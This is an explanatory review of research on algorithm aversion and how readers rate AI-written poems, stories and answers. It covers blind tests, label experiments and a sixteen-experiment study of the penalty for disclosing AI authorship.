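# Algorithm aversion and AI-written text: when audiences prefer human writing, and whether it matters

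## What algorithm aversion is and how it is measured for writing

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human's advice, decision or work to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is as good or better. Psychologists coined the term for forecasting, where a person and a formula both predict something, such as how well a student will do, and people prefer the person's prediction. Since language models such as ChatGPT began to write poems, advertisements and news articles, researchers have applied the same idea to readers. Many readers rate a text lower once they believe an AI wrote it, even if they would have liked it with no author given. These experiments borrow much of their logic from the forecasting work, but one part does not carry over well to writing.

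### Aversion and appreciation in forecasting

Formulas usually predict more accurately than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10% on average. They wanted to know why people so often choose human forecasters anyway.

In their first study, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They saw real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's final class standing as a percentile. A statistical model built from the same data also made forecasts. One group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors, a third group did both, and a control group skipped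 this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's over ten rounds, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Betting on the model was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on the human forecasts. The model still missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants by about 27. People who had seen the model's errors were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This happened in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including two in which they ranked US states by airline passengers and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. When only those who saw the model do better were counted, the effect held in three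 of the four studies, and chance could explain the result in the smaller airline study. Seeing a human's errors did not reduce people's willingness to choose the human to a comparable degree.

The larger airline study suggests a partial reason. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6, which would disappoint anyone with that expectation. They also expected to get 17 right themselves and got 2, so inflated expectations can't be the full explanation.

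Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got the opposite result by asking something slightly different. Their participants made an estimate, received a piece of advice, and then made a second estimate. The outcome was the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Weight on advice ranges from 0 for a person who ignores the advice to 1 for a person who adopts it outright. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and all of them received the same advice, 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). Some read that an algorithm had computed it, and the rest read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm description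 and 0.30 with the human one. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore move to 174 with the algorithm description and 177 with the human one.

The result held for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm "algorithm appreciation." On average, the 119 researchers they asked to predict the attraction result got the direction wrong.

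The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the appreciation experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The control groups in the 2015 studies hadn't seen one either, and they mostly preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues fairly object that other authors cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it didn't show. When they reran the airline task without any feedback, 88% of participants bet on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. So some apparent aversion to algorithms is probably attachment to one's own judgement.

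Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), which summarizes six experiments with over 56,000 participants, reports that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective (based on measurable facts) than for tasks that seem subjective (based on opinion or intuition). The researchers tested this with real advertisements for advice. For dating advice, 2.1% of the people who saw the ad clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

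Framing can also change how objective a task seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a digest of the same research, describes a follow-up in which an ad for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it told readers that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. Writing is mostly at the subjective end of this range, so these results suggest that readers would resist AI poems more than AI stock reports.

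### From advice to authorship

All the forecasting tasks had a right answer, such as the percentile at which a student finished, and participants who bet on the wrong forecaster lost money. Dietvorst and colleagues could therefore write in their subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms. Even on such tasks, whether avoidance is an error depends on what people know about performance. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data behind the claim that patients always prefer a human to a medical AI. They found that patients did so only when the two had equal track records. When patients knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred the AI. Choosing the human when the records are equal still fits the usual definition of aversion, but it does not reduce accuracy.

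A poem has no track record of this sort and no outcome to check it against. News is not much easier to judge. Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, call its quality a fuzzy concept because some people look for good prose and others for solid research or agreement with their own views. An ad comes closest to having a checkable outcome, since a company can count clicks and sales, but those figures measure the ad's effect and don't establish how good a reader should have found it.

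Researchers therefore usually define "as good or better" by a blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without being told who or what wrote them. If readers like the AI text at least as much as the human one when blind, then mark it down when they learn its source, their belief about the source has changed their judgement. Showing that this change is a bias takes a further argument. A reader who rates a paragraph as less clear because of the name on it seems to be making a mistake, since the words are the same. But someone who cares where a letter of condolence came from, and treasures it less after learning that a program composed it, has made no mistake about the sentences.

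Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, makes nearly the same distinction in economic terms. People may avoid an algorithm because they believe it is less able, a belief that can be tested and may be false, or because they dislike choosing an algorithm, which is a taste. Participants in Antoniou's experiment evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and showed no aversion. The two motives are much harder to separate for poems and essays, and a rating alone is not enough to tell which one is at work.

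### The two-by-two experiment

An experiment can measure how much of a rating comes from the words and how much from the stated author. The standard design independently varies who wrote the text (a human or an AI) and who readers are told wrote it (a human or an AI). That makes four groups, two of which are told the wrong author. Graefe and colleagues were early users of this design, with 986 readers in Germany and reports on football and finance. The computer-written reports came from software that long predates ChatGPT.

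Write $R$ for the average rating in a group, with the true author as the first subscript and the stated author as the second, so that $R_{AI,H}$ is the rating of an AI text that readers believe a human wrote. The text effect is the difference in ratings caused by who really wrote the text, whatever readers are told:

$$\text{text effect} = \frac{(R_{AI,H} + R_{AI,AI}) - (R_{H,H} + R_{H,AI})}{2}$$

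The label effect is the difference caused by what readers are told about the author, with the text held the same:

$$\text{label effect} = \frac{(R_{H,AI} + R_{AI,AI}) - (R_{H,H} + R_{AI,H})}{2}$$

A positive text effect means readers like the AI's words better. A negative label effect means an AI label lowers ratings, whether or not the label is true. An AI label is any statement that AI wrote the text or helped write it.

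Here is an example on a scale from 1 to 7. **All the numbers in it are invented.**

| Invented ratings | Told "human" | Told "AI" | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| AI text | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Readers who are told nothing about who wrote the texts rate the AI text 5.0 and the human text 4.5. Averaged over both labels, the effect of the AI text is (5.2 + 4.4 − 4.7 − 3.9) / 2 = +0.5. Averaged over both texts, the effect of the AI label is (3.9 + 4.4 − 4.7 − 5.2) / 2 = −0.8. If a publisher labels both texts honestly, readers rate the AI text 4.4, which is 0.3 below the human text's 4.7.

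That −0.3 is the text effect plus the label effect, and the algebra makes this true for any four numbers:

$$R_{AI,AI} - R_{H,H} = \text{text effect} + \text{label effect}$$

An experiment that used only honest labels would correctly show that readers rated the human text higher, but not whether they disliked the AI text itself or being told that AI wrote it.

The formulas average over two comparisons, so they can hide a difference between them. In the invented example, the AI label lowers the ratings of both texts by 0.8. If it lowered the human text's rating by 0.2 and the AI text's by 1.4, the label effect would still be −0.8, but the drop would depend on which text carried the label. Statisticians call this an interaction and test for it separately.

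In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed people advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it by human writers and half by a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. On a 5-point scale of satisfaction with the advice, human texts averaged 3.64 with a human label and 3.52 with an AI label, while AI texts averaged 4.13 and 3.91. AI texts therefore scored 0.44 higher than human texts when averaged across labels (the text effect), and they scored higher even when labelled as AI. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.17 when averaged across texts (the label effect), but this difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance.

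There are three reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers picked the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier judges had found most human-sounding, so neither set was typical. They also dropped 288 of 931 participants who could not correctly recall their instructions, and the remaining groups were uneven (268 people with the AI label, 155 with no label), so the split may no longer be random. Finally, the text effect is specific to the model that wrote the texts and does not carry over to newer models.

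The "told nothing" column is optional but useful, because it separates a penalty for AI from human favouritism, a bonus for work believed to be human. A two-by-two without it can't do this. In the invented table, readers give the AI text 5.0 with no label, 4.4 with an AI label and 5.2 with a human one, so 0.6 of the 0.8 gap is a penalty for AI and 0.2 is human favouritism. Unlabelled scores don't always fall in the middle, however. In the short-fiction experiment of *Know Your Author* (2026), stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The researchers had predicted that the unlabelled stories would score in the middle, but they scored lowest, though none of the differences was statistically reliable. Readers who are told nothing may still guess who wrote the text.

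The wording of the label also matters. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Porter and Machery on poems, some by ChatGPT 3.5, in which the human label named a well-known poet. Any advantage from that label combines the effect of human authorship with the effect of the poet's fame.

Some researchers have the same person rate a text twice instead of comparing separate groups. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants gave their impressions of a text's author, learned that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and then rated again. Comparing each reader's ratings with their own earlier ones removes much of the noise caused by differences between readers. But the purpose of the study is obvious to participants, and someone who has just been told about AI and asked to explain any change in their ratings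 may feel that a change is expected.

### Effect sizes, moderators and mediators

A drop of 0.8 on a 7-point scale is hard to compare directly with a drop of 0.17 on a 5-point scale. Cohen's d makes them comparable by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the standard deviation in the invented example were 1.6, the label effect would be −0.8 / 1.6 = −0.5. With bell-shaped scores, about 69% of readers who saw the human label would then have rated the text above the average of those who saw the AI label, so the two groups would overlap a great deal. The weight-guessing result of Logg and colleagues is 0.42. In the break-up study, the text effect is 0.41 and the label effect is roughly −0.16.

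A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. In experiments by Castelo and colleagues, one moderator was how objective the task seemed. The human adviser's advantage was large for dating and almost zero for finance, which seems more objective. For writing, the obvious candidates are the type of text and the type of reader. Experimenters can test a moderator directly by running the same comparison under different conditions.

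A mediator is a belief or feeling through which an effect is thought to work, and it is hard to establish. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that seeing the model err lowered people's confidence in it, which led them to bet against it. Their statistics fit that account in all four studies where they could test it. But participants reported their confidence only after placing the bet, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. The same problem affects many explanations of why readers rate AI text lower. Researchers typically ask for a rating, then ask how much effort or feeling seemed to go into the writing, and find that the answers are correlated. This could happen because perceived effort drove the rating, or because readers who disliked the text then looked for reasons.

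## How readers judge AI writing when they are not told who wrote it

In most blind tests, ordinary readers could not tell AI text from human text, and they liked the AI text at least as much. But people who often use AI for their own writing are good at spotting it, and readers trained as writers rejected AI prose that the general public was happy with.

### Whether readers can tell

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. Stanford HAI, the AI institute at Hancock's university, reports that they were right 50–52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

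Participants often agreed with each other, however, as Fronteras Desk's *People can't tell AI-generated profiles from human ones* notes, probably because they shared the same wrong ideas about how people write. They took first-person pronouns, mentions of family and talk of past events as signs of a human author. But first-person pronouns and family words were just as common in the AI profiles, which makes sense, since a model that learns from dating profiles will learn to mention family. In three of the six experiments, Jakesch and colleagues used these mistakes to produce AI profiles that seemed "more human than human" to readers.

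A reader mistaking AI text for human writing is not much evidence that the text is good. A dull profile can pass as human because it mentions a grandmother. The first version of this work appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so people were already failing to tell AI profiles from human ones when the models were much weaker.

For other kinds of text, readers' accuracy ranges from chance to somewhat better than chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news text and could not reliably tell human articles from those of any of six language models. In a Temple University study, 194 people reading short social media and news posts were 57% accurate. The team deliberately used the model's output as it came, and Chein, one of the researchers, points out that AI text feels much more human once a person has refined it or picked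 the best of several attempts, as real users often do. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who read justifications for moral and non-moral choices identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

Participants in Porter and Machery's study did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten well-known English-language poets and used the first five it produced for each, without selecting the best. Each of 1,634 participants read ten poems, five real and five imitations, and together they classified 46.6% correctly. With over 16,000 judgements, the difference from 50% is not luck. Participants judged the AI poems to be human more often than the real ones.

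The result was similar for short fiction. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sears and Weisberg had 905 people read both human and AI stories and guess the origin of each. The readers did no better than chance. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), 39% of answers were correct in one of the two guessing studies and 52% in the other.

In the same studies, people who reported more expertise with AI guessed better, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not. The advantage can be very large. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles and mark each as human or AI. When five frequent users of AI for writing voted on each article, the majority was wrong about one of the 300. They relied partly on words that language models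 overuse and partly on broader qualities such as formality and originality. A vote of five people cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single frequent user would probably do somewhat worse. The claim that readers can't tell describes the average participant in these studies, and it may become less true as more people write with AI.

Working with language professionally doesn't seem to give people the same skill. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author. Nearly as many translators labelled the stories exactly backwards as labelled them correctly.

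Most readers also miss differences that software can find. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes work at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind on more than 50,000 AI stories, which over-explained their themes and favoured tidy plots with a single thread. Using features such as plot, character and the order of events, a program could separate human from AI stories with an F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, of 93%. The stories were about 5,000 words each, so a clumsy plot is easier to detect in them than in a dating profile.

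### Which text readers prefer

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 new participants rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and the AI poems scored higher on average. Some participants were not told who wrote the poems, and the rest were told either that a human did or that an AI did. The AI poems probably scored higher because ChatGPT's imitations were easier to follow. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a participant who complained, in all capitals, that a T. S. Eliot poem made no sense and did not come from someone with feelings. Porter and Machery suspect that many readers mistook the difficulty of real poems for machine incoherence. If so, the same reaction explains both the lower ratings of the human poems and the wrong guesses about who wrote them.

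Sears and Weisberg used the two-by-two design. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Il Foglio reports that everyone read all six, but in the preprint, each person read one. Every reader also saw a true or false statement about the author, so this part of the study wasn't blind, but the design still separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

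Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human stories for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio. The AI stories scored about another 3% higher when readers believed that a human had written them, which roughly measures the effect of the label. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories falsely labelled as human received the highest ratings. Readers in this experiment were prejudiced against AI, but less than they preferred its text. If the percentages are comparable, and the label matters about as much for human stories, an AI story labelled as AI would still score about 3% higher on quality than a human story labelled as human (6 − 3).

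The study used only three human stories and three AI ones, so although its averages over 1,682 readers are fairly precise, three better human stories might have removed or reversed the gap. Chu and Liu, writing in Down To Earth, report the reverse result from experiments in which over 2,000 participants read stories by people and by ChatGPT. In three of the experiments, readers generally felt more drawn into the human stories ("transported"), whichever author the label gave. Chu and Liu published in 2024, so an older model may explain part of the difference. But ChatGPT wrote only three narratives for them, so it is hard to know whether the model or the choice of stories mattered more.

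Readers also tend to prefer AI answers to practical questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people popular questions, each with an answer by a human or an AI, and told half of the participants the source. Participants tended to prefer the AI answers overall, but the preference was significantly smaller among those who knew the source. The researchers call this a bias, but that may be too hasty for factual answers. Readers usually can't check these on the spot, so someone who knows that language models sometimes invent facts has a reason to trust an AI's answer less, however well it reads.

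The smaller fiction tests mostly had similar results. For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), Farrell asked 20 volunteers at a public library in the small town of Mortara to rate how much they liked each story from the translator study, from 0 to 10. He did not mention AI. One story was *L'incosciente* by Alberto Moravia, a major Italian novelist, and ChatGPT-4o had written the other two to resemble it in plot and style. Among the 18 people who rated all three, Moravia's story averaged 6.83 and the AI stories 7.33 and 7.42. Those gaps are about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation and could easily be chance with 18 readers. The result rules out little beyond a strong blind preference for Moravia among these readers.

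The readers' comments are more informative than their scores. They praised Moravia's humour, dialogue and characters, and criticised his pace. They called the AI stories fluid, clear and moving, but also predictable, clichéd or preachy. One reader thought Moravia's story might be by the English novelist Nick Hornby, while the AI stories reminded people of Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, so the imitations may have seemed more typically Italian than Moravia's own story. Nobody mentioned the grammatical errors and English-sounding phrasing that Farrell had noted in the AI texts in his earlier studies. One participant, who regularly checked university students' work for AI use, identified both AI stories. She also seems to have known about Farrell's research, which would have given her a reason for suspicion that the others lacked. She still gave the AI stories 5 and 7.

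A larger but less careful test came from Mark Lawrence, a fantasy novelist, who posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog in August 2025. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that Lawrence and three other professional authors wrote four of them, ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four, and 964 people rated them. Lawrence (2025) reports that readers guessed authorship no better than chance, that the AI stories scored higher on average, and that an AI story was rated highest. One of the human authors also took the test and got four of five guesses wrong. Lawrence warns that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. His readers chose to take part, and he both wrote and selected stories for the contest. But fans of a fantasy novelist should be better judges of fantasy than people recruited at random, and they had no obvious reason to want the AI to win.

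Readers in these tests usually prefer AI writing by a modest margin. In a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran with more than 86,000 readers, 54% preferred the AI passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) cites this figure in support of its own results. Blind ratings of advertising copy also favour AI. But in the moral Turing test, people showed no overall preference when asked how much they agreed with the justifications.

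### Why trained readers judged differently

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared how two kinds of reader judged the same texts. They recruited 28 people from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers got 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the excerpt. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same instructions.

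In blind judging, readers saw one human and one AI excerpt side by side, chose the better-written one, and explained their choice in two or three sentences. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to its style. Three of the 28 MFA writers and about 20 of the 516 college-educated general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work.

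The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on that author's writing. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages that the human writers had to emulate.

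In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI excerpt over the human one, and below 1 means the reverse. The last column gives the estimated share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won.

| Readers and question | Ordinary prompting (odds ratio) | Fine-tuned model (odds ratio) | Fine-tuned model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
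| MFA-trained, closeness to style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, closeness to style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

Odds ratios make preferences look stronger than the underlying choices do, as the 58% reported with the odds ratio of 1.87 shows. The pattern is still clear. With ordinary prompting, trained readers strongly preferred the human writers on both style and quality. General readers saw no difference in style but preferred the AI's writing on quality, choosing it in 50–62% of comparisons depending on the model. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a wider margin.

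The best evidence on why the groups differ comes from an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers were much less likely to choose those the detector scored as more machine-like, while the score made far less difference to general readers' choices. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector score and trained readers' choices, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Most of the link is unexplained, but the result fits the idea that people who read a lot of fiction and comment on other people's drafts grow tired of stock phrases that casual readers don't notice.

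The trained readers disliked how the prompted models wrote, but their choices changed when training changed the models' writing. So they had no fixed distaste for machine prose, at least when they didn't know who wrote it.

The claim that the fine-tuned models beat "expert human writers" is more debatable. The human writers were imitating someone else, which is a different skill from writing in their own voice, and nobody compared the AI's excerpts with the originals for quality. Each fine-tuned model had also trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages to go on. And each model produced just one excerpt, so the fine-tuning result depends on 30 AI texts. That is still far more than in the short-story experiments, and the AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky excerpts can't explain the result. But a fair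 summary is that fine-tuned GPT-4o was better than talented young writers at imitating authors in 450-word excerpts.

### What a blind preference measures

A higher rating in these experiments often means that a text was easier to read. Weisberg has said that AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process, and that the AI stories in her experiment usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University quoted in Il Foglio, thinks language models learn to be a sort of average, inoffensive character that appeals to almost everyone.

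How much that matters depends on the kind of text. Being easy to follow is a large part of what makes an answer to a practical question good. It is less clear that the poem people enjoy more on one quick reading is the better poem, because some poems reward a second reading and experiments rarely allow for one. This doesn't make the participants wrong. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet whose work Porter and Machery used, told the *Washington Post* that people who liked the AI poems had had a good experience with a poem, and that she didn't care who wrote it. The ratings are evidence of that experience, but not much evidence of whether readers would return to the poems or remember them.

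Individual readers also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how often readers in each group picked the same excerpt, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality with ordinary prompting, it was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. General readers leaned towards the AI as a group but hardly agreed about any particular pair. A publisher therefore could not infer that most of its customers would choose the AI version of a given text, or that one kind of prose would suit them all.

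Most of the texts were also short. Lawrence's stories were about 350 words long, the excerpts in the style of famous authors were at most 450, and Farrell's longest story was about 1,800. Short texts suit language models because a writer can finish 400 words without developing a character or keeping a plot consistent. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models available when they wrote could not do these things across thousands of words without human help, though they expected that to change. Readers' preference for AI excerpts is therefore weak evidence that they would prefer AI novels.

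The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026. Jakesch and colleagues worked before ChatGPT existed, and Porter and Machery used ChatGPT 3.5. Farrell used a model of the GPT-4o generation, as did Chakrabarty and colleagues. Farrell's paper on readers came out in 2026, but he ran the session in January 2025. The newest model named in any of these preference tests is ChatGPT 5, in Lawrence's informal one. The finding most likely to be out of date is that trained readers reject ordinary prompted prose. They rejected the habits of 2024 models, and they accepted one of those same models once fine-tuning had removed many of the habits. Whether a newer model needs fine-tuning for these readers to accept it depends on how many of those habits it still has.

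## What an AI label does to readers' ratings

Readers usually rate a text a little lower when told that AI wrote it, even if the words are the same. The drop is small, but researchers have found it with poems, short stories, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. One team spent more than a year trying to eliminate it and mostly failed.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024, and preregistered them all, filing their plans before collecting data. Participants read a short piece of creative writing and rated it. Some read beforehand that an AI had written it, and others that a person had, usually described as "a participant in a prior study."

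ChatGPT actually wrote the pieces in 15 of the 16 experiments, so the design measures the effect of the label and not of the text itself. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the results are not evidence about how good AI writing is.

According to *The authenticity penalty*, a digest of the research for publishers, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, with a pooled Cohen's d of 0.24. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. A d of 0.24 is small. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. But readers' preferences for AI text in blind tests are often small too. A 6.2% penalty could cancel the 6% quality advantage that AI stories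 had in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, although the label effect there was about half as large.

The project's early results pointed to a different conclusion. In a pilot, 1,383 Americans each read one of six ChatGPT pieces of 500 to 600 words, either factual or fictional, on subjects such as the moon landing. Ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment did not detectably differ between readers told that the author was ChatGPT and readers told it was "an author". An experiment with poems did find that the AI label lowered ratings, mainly for poems in the first person. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, concluded that people were generally open to AI writing and reacted badly only when it imitated human experience. They withdrew that preprint in June 2024, and by then their later experiments had given the idea little support. They left the pilot out of the pooled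 figure because it included non-fiction, though adding it back gives similar results.

### Changing the text

The first five experiments (1a to 1e) varied the writing itself, mostly to test whether the penalty grows when a text seems more human. Study 1a, the poetry experiment from the withdrawn preprint, seemed to support this idea. Each of its 1,342 participants read a ChatGPT poem about impermanence, regret or memory, written in the first or third person. On a 7-point scale, the AI label reduced enjoyment from 4.99 to 4.58 for the first-person poems, but only from 4.68 to 4.64 for the third-person poems, which were almost identical apart from perspective.

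This difference mostly disappeared in Study 1c, in which 2,753 people read stories by GPT-4. The label lowered ratings of quality and creativity by about 0.2 for both kinds of story. Enjoyment fell more for the first-person stories (0.43 versus 0.24), but that gap could be due to chance. Raj and colleagues suggest that the type of text, the better model or the fading novelty of ChatGPT might explain the change. The original result may also have been partly luck.

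Study 1b compared poems with prose and varied whether the mood was positive, negative or neutral. Averaged over all six texts, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity and quality by about 0.2 and enjoyment by about 0.3. The neutral prose piece was the exception, as readers rated its quality slightly higher when they thought ChatGPT had written it. The main analysis found a significant label effect on enjoyment but not on creativity or quality. However, it allowed the label effect to vary by mood and format, so its main estimate of that effect applies only to neutral prose.

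The type of character made no consistent difference either. In Study 1d, the AI label reduced enjoyment of stories about humans from 5.11 to 4.73, but stories about aliens scored 4.55 with the human label and 4.56 with the AI label. Study 1e repeated the test with new stories, added robot characters and more participants (3,510 in the final sample), and the exception for aliens disappeared. Instead, the penalty on creativity and quality was larger for stories about animals, which nobody had predicted. With several kinds of character and three ratings in each experiment, a few differences like these should turn up by chance.

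### Changing the setting and the image of the AI

In Study 2, the researchers asked half of the 3,590 participants to rate the artistry of a piece and the other half to rate its objective quality and coherence, using the same texts for both groups. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount in both groups, even though people tend to trust algorithms more with objective tasks. This doesn't quite test whether the label has less effect on objective writing, since both groups read fiction.

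Five more experiments tested whether changing what participants thought of the AI would reduce the penalty. In Study 3a, participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, its cognitive abilities, or quantum computers. The articles changed their opinions of what AI can do but didn't reduce the penalty. Study 3b gave participants either a factual description of the author or one that made the author seem more human, and neither reduced the penalty.

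Giving an AI author a human persona did not consistently increase the penalty for an AI label. In Study 3c, the researchers gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, and described it in human terms. They expected this to backfire, and in that study it did. The AI label had no significant effect on the appeal of a piece when the AI was anonymous, but a clear negative effect when it had a human persona. They ran the experiment twice more, the second time with an even more human persona, and both times participants penalised the anonymous and humanised AIs by similar amounts. Study 4b, which also included a humanised AI, had the same result. Together, these results don't support advising publishers never to give an AI author a name and a face.

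The two experiments in the fourth group, 4a and 4b, asked whether the label leaves readers with mixed feelings. Participants rated the positive qualities of a piece while ignoring the negative ones ($P$), and then the reverse ($N$). The researchers combined the answers using a standard formula:

$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|$$

A reader who scores both sides 3 gets an ambivalence score of 3, and one who scores them 3 and 1 gets 0. The AI label lowered the appeal of the writing in both experiments but did not raise ambivalence in either, so readers don't seem to have felt especially torn about the pieces.

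These failures to change the penalty are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because it takes far more people to show that a penalty has shrunk than to show that it exists. Studies 3c, 3d and 3e each had about 900 participants in four groups, so each would miss even the complete removal of a 0.24 penalty more than half the time. Study 2 was large enough to detect complete removal, but would probably have missed a halving of the penalty in one group. The five experiments with a humanised AI are decent evidence that a persona does not remove the penalty, but they can't show that it makes no difference.

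### Prize-winning stories and human help

The last three experiments tested whether readers rate writing credited to a person who used AI more favorably than writing credited to AI alone. The table shows the average appeal of the same texts under three different labels.

| Experiment | Texts | People | "Human" | "AI" | "Human using AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | ChatGPT pieces | 856 | 5.80 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
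| 5b | ChatGPT pieces | 665 | 5.76 | 5.44 | 5.32 |
| 5c | Prize-winning human stories | 1,572 | 4.94 | 4.58 | 4.64 |

Study 5c matters most because it shows that the penalty for an AI label doesn't depend on AI having written the text. The other 15 studies leave open the possibility that ChatGPT's stories have weaknesses that readers forgive in a person but notice once they know to look for a machine. Raj and colleagues therefore used five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without any help from AI. After adjusting for which story each person read, the AI label reduced appeal by 0.393 points, and a label describing a person using an AI model reduced it by 0.390. Both drops are about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the project's average.

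The label's effect is small compared with the differences between stories. The best-liked prize-winning story scored about 2.6 points higher than the least-liked one, more than six times the effect of the label. The prize-winners also scored lower than the ChatGPT pieces, even when both were labeled as human-written. The two groups were rated in separate experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the blind tests in which ordinary readers preferred AI prose.

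Human involvement did not reduce the penalty in any of the three experiments. But "using an AI model" could mean anything from fixing commas to generating the whole plot, and some participants may have assumed that the AI did most of the work. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) looked at the level and type of help, and found that quality ratings for argumentative essays and creative stories fell especially when the AI had generated new content. A label that specified light editing might therefore lower ratings less than the one in Study 5c.

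### Choosing between two labelled texts

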